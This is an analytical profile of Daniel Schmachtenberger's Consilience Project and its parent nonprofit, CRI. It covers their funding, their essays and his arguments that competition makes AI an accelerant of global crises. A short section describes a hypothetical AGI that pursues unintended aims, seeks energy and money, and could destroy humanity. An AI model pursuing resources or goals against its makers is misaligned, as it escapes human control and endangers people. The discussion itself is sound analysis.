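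The objection is that readers also use an author's name to check for expertise and conflicts of interest. Burja's advice about the North Korea report was to find out who was behind it, but readers of an unsigned article can look into only the organisation. In 2022 CRI paid "Bismark Llc", almost certainly Burja's own firm, Bismarck Analysis, $170,000 to produce situational assessments. That isn't improper, but someone reading about Chinese investment might want to know that a consultancy with other clients wrote the article. CRI publishes a list of staff and contributors and takes full responsibility for the content. The Economist also leaves most of its articles unsigned, but it has had well over a century to earn readers' trust.

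Schmachtenberger also promised to close the project after five years. He argued that an organisation that depends on a problem has a reason never to solve it, and that a fixed end would show other groups that this one was not competing with them for power. Burja added that after five years the project would either have failed or no longer be needed. But Schmachtenberger himself expected the cultural change they wanted to take much longer than that. The deadline also applied only to the publication, so CRI, the organisation above it, still had an incentive to keep going.

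The project was to end with a public post-mortem. Schmachtenberger thought this would push the team to help other groups, since the project would look like a failure unless those groups had improved. The weakness is that the team would be judging its own work against aims that are very hard to measure. The launch material that Sloww collected defines success as more hope that people can make sense of things, less polarisation and better public debate, but gives no baseline or target for any of them.

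### What became of it

The project published at least 18 articles, as Sloww's author wrote a paywalled synthesis of the first 18. Burja had expected the pace to quicken, but *About the Project* now states, in an undated notice, that the publication no longer releases articles "at a regular cadence" and will publish related work at varying intervals. One of the later essays, *Development in Progress*, came out in July 2024.

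The five years ended in the spring of 2026, and the site's copyright notice is dated that year. Schmachtenberger had always allowed for the site to stay up as an archive, but planning further articles is inconsistent with his promise. *About the Project* mentions neither the five-year limit nor the post-mortem, and the project appears to have continued at a slower pace instead of closing.

Its emphasis also changed. In 2021 Schmachtenberger said the project would eventually have to reach everybody, starting with people willing to spend half an hour on a demanding article and using animations and podcasts to bring in the rest. He also planned online forums and a second branch to support other groups working on education, journalism and social media, although he already lacked the staff for it. By 2022 CRI's tax return described the intended readers as people in a position to help design future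 systems. The four articles on the project's home page are all general essays. One, *How to Mislead with Facts*, discusses how people can use verified facts to support false conclusions, which is also a theme of the brick study.

The team hoped above all that others would imitate the project, so readership was not the best measure of its success. The project published its meta-news methods so that newsrooms could copy them. Schmachtenberger's own theory suggests that few would, because an outlet that spends weeks on a story the public has forgotten will lose readers to outlets that don't. This is a multipolar trap of the kind he had been describing for years. He hoped that good examples would teach readers to demand better journalism, but he had no way to protect the first newsroom that adopted the methods from losing its audience.

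### The money behind it

The US tax authorities recognised CRI as a tax-exempt nonprofit corporation in January 2020, according to the directory entry *Civilization Research Initiative*. Its tax records use "Initiative" instead of the "Institute" in its public name. Its earliest listed foundation grants were small: $100,000 from the Margaret M. Bloomfield Family Foundation in 2020 and $25,000 from the Yavanna Foundation in 2021.

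The most complete figures are for 2022, from extracts of CRI's tax return that Intellispect published. CRI had two employees and spent most of its money on contractors. Stein received $150,500 for papers on social theory, Webb $161,000 for technical work and Pope $116,000 for managing relations with donors. Schmachtenberger received $105,000 for a reported 80 hours of work a week. The board had five members, including the technology critic Tristan Harris, who was unpaid.

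These accounts also covered CRI's work outside The Consilience Project. In the same return, CRI reported advising leaders in government and business, experimenting with forms of governance, and writing white papers that it circulated privately. Circulating papers privately is somewhat at odds with the project's commitment to open access, though that commitment covered only the publication.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end |
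|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,265,045 | $1,487,075 | $1,650,369 |
| 2023 | $4.1 million | about $3 million (estimate) | $2.7 million |
| 2024 | probably $2.2 million | about $4.4 million (estimate) | $483,000 |

The later rows are less certain. Lucido's *Civilization Research Initiative* gives the revenue and assets for 2023, when NoVo granted another $2 million, but it also lists zero spending and a $180,000 salary, which is plainly an error. Grantable's *Civilization Research Initiative* gives the 2024 assets, which were down 82% in a year. Granted lists the same assets with revenue of $2.2 million but doesn't state the year. The two spending estimates come from comparing each year's revenue with the change in assets, and they ignore any change in what CRI owed.

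If the estimates are roughly right, CRI spent about three times as much in 2024 as in 2022. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to explain why regular publication ended, at least if it ended before 2025. CRI more likely moved its staff and funds to other work. It also ran down its reserves, which by the end of 2024 would have covered about six weeks of spending at that year's rate.

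## How did AI come to the centre of his work?

At least some of CRI's other work concerned AI. In July 2024 Schmachtenberger discussed AI's environmental effects with Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification. Hagens said that Schmachtenberger's team had compiled more than 20 pages of references on the subject (The Great Simplification, 2024). Schmachtenberger had worried about AI for years, but he seems to have begun devoting whole interviews to it only after ChatGPT made it front-page news. He also revised his account of what causes the metacrisis, putting AI close to the centre.

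Hagens is the best witness to Schmachtenberger's early interest in AI. In The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), he recalled that the two had got to know each other about three years earlier, at a five- or six-day meeting in Washington, D.C. Hagens wanted to discuss energy and money, while Schmachtenberger was focused on existential risk and particularly on coming advances in AI. Hagens was a friend speaking from memory, and by the end of the recording he was saying four years instead of three. But he was also admitting that he had been wrong to think for so long that resource limits mattered far more than AI, and he said he owed Schmachtenberger an apology.

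AI played a smaller part in Schmachtenberger's public talks. In 2016 he spoke of computing as an exponential technology and of an AI system that would recommend supplements. In 2021 AI came up mostly as the software that ranks posts on social media. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, in the episode *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, Fridman, himself an AI researcher, introduced him by citing his work on public sensemaking.

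In 2023, Schmachtenberger and Hagens interrupted a series they were recording to hold a conversation whose stated subject was AI. It lasted over three hours. Schmachtenberger said they interrupted the series because of the public attention to AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier.

His interest in AI was old and the timing of his turn to it followed the news, but his theory had also changed. He had earlier named win-lose games, multiplied by exponential technology, as the main generator function behind the world's crises. He now told Hagens that the underlying dynamic was "narrow goal-achieving", by which he meant getting better at achieving goals that consider only some people, some effects and a short period. Rivalry still drove the race, but economic growth became a by-product. Since he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, AI became a more powerful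 form of the metacrisis's cause rather than just one dangerous technology among several.

### Harris and the Center for Humane Technology

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticising social media. He and Schmachtenberger appeared together on at least two podcasts in 2021, the Center's Your Undivided Attention in June and Joe Rogan's in November. According to Intellispect, Harris served on CRI's board for two hours a week in 2022, but it is unclear whether he is still a member.

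Harris began to focus publicly on AI at about the same time. In spring 2023 he and Aza Raskin, another of the Center's founders, gave a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which they described social media feeds as humanity's first contact with AI and the new chatbots as its second. They had already spent years on the harm done by ranking software, so this was a small change of subject. It is harder to say who influenced whom. A machine-made summary by StationLM of a conversation between Harris and Hagens lists Schmachtenberger as an influence on both men, which is weak evidence but consistent with the rest of the record.

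The two organisations have also shared staff. Alex Randall, who has been an editor at The Consilience Project and co-wrote an essay for it, now works for the Center, according to *Reclaiming Progress* (2026), an episode of the Accidental Gods podcast released on 1 December. The host says Randall used to work with the project, so its team page, which still lists him, is probably out of date.

### Two essays on technology

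It is not known how much Schmachtenberger contributed to CRI's unsigned essays, but he told Hagens that "we wrote" the first of these two, *Technology is Not Values Neutral*. The essay's entry (2022) on upcarta, a reading recommendation site, dates it to 26 June 2022.

The essay rejects the belief that whether a tool is good or bad depends only on who uses it. The Consilience Project calls this belief "technological orthodoxy" and offers the car as a counterexample. Cars changed where people bought food, met and worked, and so changed their families, although nobody designed them to do that. *Ending Nihilistic Design*, the project's page for an interview about the essay, adds the bathroom scale, which changed what people meant by health. A scale shows weight but not strength or sleep, so someone who uses one every morning may start to think of health as weight.

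Schmachtenberger told Hagens that a tool helps its users win at something, which forces others to adopt it. Using it then trains everyone in new habits, so a society can acquire values that nobody chose.

Philosophers had accepted much of this already. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, writes that philosophers of technology widely reject the neutrality thesis, but that it remains unclear whether talk of values "in" a technology is a figure of speech or an empirical claim. The essay is most useful as a claim about causes, which researchers could test. The cause may run the other way, since people who already care about their weight are the ones who buy scales. Designing for values wasn't new either. Researchers pioneered value sensitive design in the 1990s, according to *About VSD*, an introduction to the method. The essay had more to offer people who build things. Rutt, who had designed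 products and businesses for over 40 years, told Zak Stein in the Jim Rutt Show episode *Zak Stein on Ending Nihilistic Design* that it had got him thinking.

*Development in Progress* (2024), the essay that Randall co-wrote, describes how present ideas of progress arose and what they leave out. Randall also discussed it on the Denizen podcast, in *Redefining Progress*. Schmachtenberger had made a similar case when speaking to Hagens a year before the essay came out. He accepted that antibiotics and lower infant mortality were real gains, but objected that people measure a project by what it set out to improve and leave out the people it harmed.

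He gave the example of an agency that fights hunger. Its budget depends on how many people it feeds, and fertiliser and pesticides raise that number. Its figures don't include the damage these chemicals do to soil, pollinators and coastal waters. An official who gave them up to prevent that damage would miss the target, so the harm can happen without anyone being greedy or careless.

This is a good argument for fuller accounts, but it doesn't settle whether they would show more benefit or more harm. In 1800 about four in ten children died before they were five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. A full account has to include that decline as well as the dead zones. Schmachtenberger doesn't want people to give up technology. He calls himself a techno-optimist, provided something other than the present economy directs what people build.

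### How an obedient AI could do harm

The 2023 conversation is the fullest available statement of his argument about AI. It begins with a thought experiment in which some peoples refuse to yoke and whip an ox because they revere the buffalo. Their neighbours plough, store more grain, raise more children and survive the bad years, so they win when the two sides compete for land. Schmachtenberger called such a technology "obligate" for rivals, much as he had described new weapons to Rutt.

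How binding this is depends on the size of the advantage. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and secretly built a huge programme. The Soviet cheating supports his warnings about agreements, but the United States gave up these weapons without losing the Cold War. AI fits his argument better because it helps with nearly everything.

Schmachtenberger next argues that computing, unlike a nuclear weapon, makes its owner better at genetic engineering and at building drones. It also helps with propaganda, finance and the design of chips for better AI. Engineers call a technology "dual use" if it has both civilian and military applications, and he calls AI "omni-use". Software that searches for new drugs can also search for poisons, and a company that builds it for medicine makes the search easier for everyone else, whatever their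 purpose.

He then asks who directs this extra ability. Hagens calls the world economy a "superorganism" because it pursues growth like a single creature, though nobody is in charge. AI mostly serves companies that must make a profit and governments that fear one another. Within each of them, Schmachtenberger argues, people who see mainly the opportunity move faster than those who stop to study the risks. The faster group reaches the market first and uses its earnings to lobby, while the cautious are left with small nonprofits that few people listen to.

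So an AI could do exactly what its owners ask and still make the metacrisis worse. His example is a mineral deposit that costs slightly too much to mine. AI makes extraction more efficient, the mine opens, and total damage rises. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. Hagens said that energy efficiency had improved by 36% since 1990, while energy use had grown by 63%.

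Those figures do not show that efficiency caused the rise, since the world's population also grew by about half. The paradox depends on how much output grows. If AI cuts the energy needed to make each unit of a product by 20%, total energy use rises only if output grows by more than 25%. That will happen in some industries and not in others, and Schmachtenberger did not estimate how often.

### AI with goals of its own

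Many researchers worry more that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to pursue almost any goal, might follow aims its makers never intended. Schmachtenberger takes this risk seriously. He told Hagens that such a system would probably seek energy and money whatever its final goal, because both are useful for nearly everything, and that it could destroy humanity in the process. He thought the world was moving towards AGI much faster than towards making it safe. The Great Simplification lists an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AGI to kill everyone, among Schmachtenberger's recommendations. Schmachtenberger disagreed with Yudkowsky only in believing there was still a way forward.

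He distinguishes two dangers of AI. One is runaway AGI, a risk within the metacrisis alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The other is that AI used by ordinary companies and armies "is an accelerant" of all these risks, which would remain true even if the problem of runaway AGI were solved.

Schmachtenberger argued that an AI will serve the goals of the group that makes it, so a group could build AGI safely only if its own goal were the thriving of all life. No company or state has that goal. He concluded that nobody can safely build increasingly general AI under capitalism and in a world of competing nations.

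The conclusion is too strong. A group with perfect motives could still make a technical mistake, which he half admitted by saying such a group could "possibly" succeed. A builder with narrower aims might also produce a safe enough system, if it stays under human control and the law limits its uses. People have run dangerous industries tolerably well without first agreeing on what is good for all life.

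His alternative is a "third attractor", a future that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. He expects ecological collapse if AI serves the markets, and unchecked power if one central system runs the economy instead. He wants new institutions that use computing much as democracy used the printing press, to let large numbers of people coordinate without a single ruler. He gave no design for such institutions and admitted that putting the idea into practice was the tricky part.

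### Objections

AI may help to solve the problems on Schmachtenberger's list, and he has named many of the benefits himself, including cancer treatments, fusion, better batteries and crops that absorb more carbon. He said that if he had a daughter dying of cancer, he would find talk of slowing AI down cruel. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI's long-term effect to be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*). Schmachtenberger argues that the same progress lowers the barrier to biological weapons, and that under present incentives the harms outgrow the gains, but he has not drawn up a comparison of the two. The Great Simplification's page for the 2024 episode *Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares* also describes AI's present course as leading to ecological destruction.

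The account contains few testable forecasts. Hagens said in 2024 that Schmachtenberger had been "very accurate" about AI since they met, but he gave no examples when introducing the episode and said he expected energy shortages and other limits to arrive first. The clearest number in the 2023 conversation came from Hagens, who asked why climate campaigners were not discussing the possibility that AI could bring carbon dioxide to 500 parts per million in a decade. The level was then about 421, so it would have to rise by almost 8 a year, more than twice the usual pace. Schmachtenberger neither endorsed the figure nor offered another.

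He also said little about technical safety, such as how to test a model or detect deception. He told Hagens that he was not an AI expert, and two of his details were wrong, though his argument does not depend on either. He called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was a large investor but not its owner. He also said that a Google program had mastered chess by playing itself a trillion times in three hours, whereas DeepMind reported about 44 million games in nine hours.

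Safety methods affect competition, although he could argue that they are useless if competition stops companies from using them. He said that international agreements are hard because no country can tell whether another is secretly cheating, and a reliable way to monitor large training runs would help fix that. Technical work is therefore part of his own solution, but he leaves it almost entirely to others.

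### "Reality Check" and the record since

*Reality Check*, dated 30 January 2025, appears to be the Civilization Research Institute's (CRI's) main publication of that year. It applies the lesson Schmachtenberger drew from his campaign against elephant poaching to almost every attempt to improve the world. CRI claims that no past strategy is a precedent for the change now needed, and that the usual methods of reform are "primary causes of the metacrisis".

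One of the examples is AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit meant to reduce the danger from market-driven AI, then joined the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to concentrate on safety, took money from Google and Amazon, and became another competitor. This is good evidence that competition can divert a safety project from its purpose, but not that the race would have been slower without the two companies, since Google was already investing heavily. Their defenders say that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it should be people who worry about it. Schmachtenberger had told Hagens that everyone in a race believes this about themselves.

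CRI also addresses the Montreal Protocol, the most awkward case for his theory. It notes that DuPont accepted a ban on CFCs, which destroy ozone, only after patenting replacements, and that a later generation of substitutes warms the atmosphere. That side effect is real, but it is a much smaller harm than the original. Tonne for tonne, the main refrigerant CFC traps over seven times as much heat as the substitute that replaced it in most fridges and cars. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down the substitutes as well.

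Elsewhere in the document, CRI accuses others of bad accounting but is careless with its own evidence. It writes that about as many people live in extreme poverty as in 1800, without mentioning in that passage that the world's population has grown eightfold, so the share has fallen from most of humanity to about a tenth. It also claims that the American chestnut once produced a hundred times more food calories than all US industrial agriculture does today. For that to be true, even if American farms grew only what Americans eat, each of the roughly four billion trees would have had to drop about three tonnes of nuts a year.

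CRI acknowledges some successes, such as the campaign against Guinea worm disease, which relied on education and simple water filters. It argues that the campaign worked because no powerful interest profited from the disease. This idea is more useful than the main claim because researchers could compare reforms that faced rich opponents with those that did not.

Dated talks or posts by Schmachtenberger from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, and *Reality Check* does not name him as an author. CRI's site also hosts a paper titled *Prudent Problem Solving*. The title suggests a sequel, since CRI wrote in *Reality Check* that it was developing new methods for designing solutions.

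### The calls for a slower pace

Meanwhile, the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask for limits. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block risky training. He also proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

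These calls fit Schmachtenberger's view of races quite well. One would expect people caught in a multipolar trap to ask for a rule that binds everyone instead of slowing down alone, and the leaders' companies kept releasing stronger models that autumn. He had also told Hagens that an agreement to slow down was the necessary first step. The calls fit less well with his picture of industry leaders who play down the danger, since these leaders describe it openly. If a law that bound everyone passed and worked, it would count against his claim that capitalism cannot produce general AI safely.

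Schmachtenberger and Hagens had discussed a similar idea in 2023. Schmachtenberger explained the Sabbath as a rule to prevent a race, because without it those who worked seven days a week would get ahead and everyone else would have to do the same. Hagens suggested that AI needed an equivalent. The biblical penalty for breaking the Sabbath was death, and Amodei's waiting period would also need a penalty, one that applied even to labs in countries that had not agreed to it.
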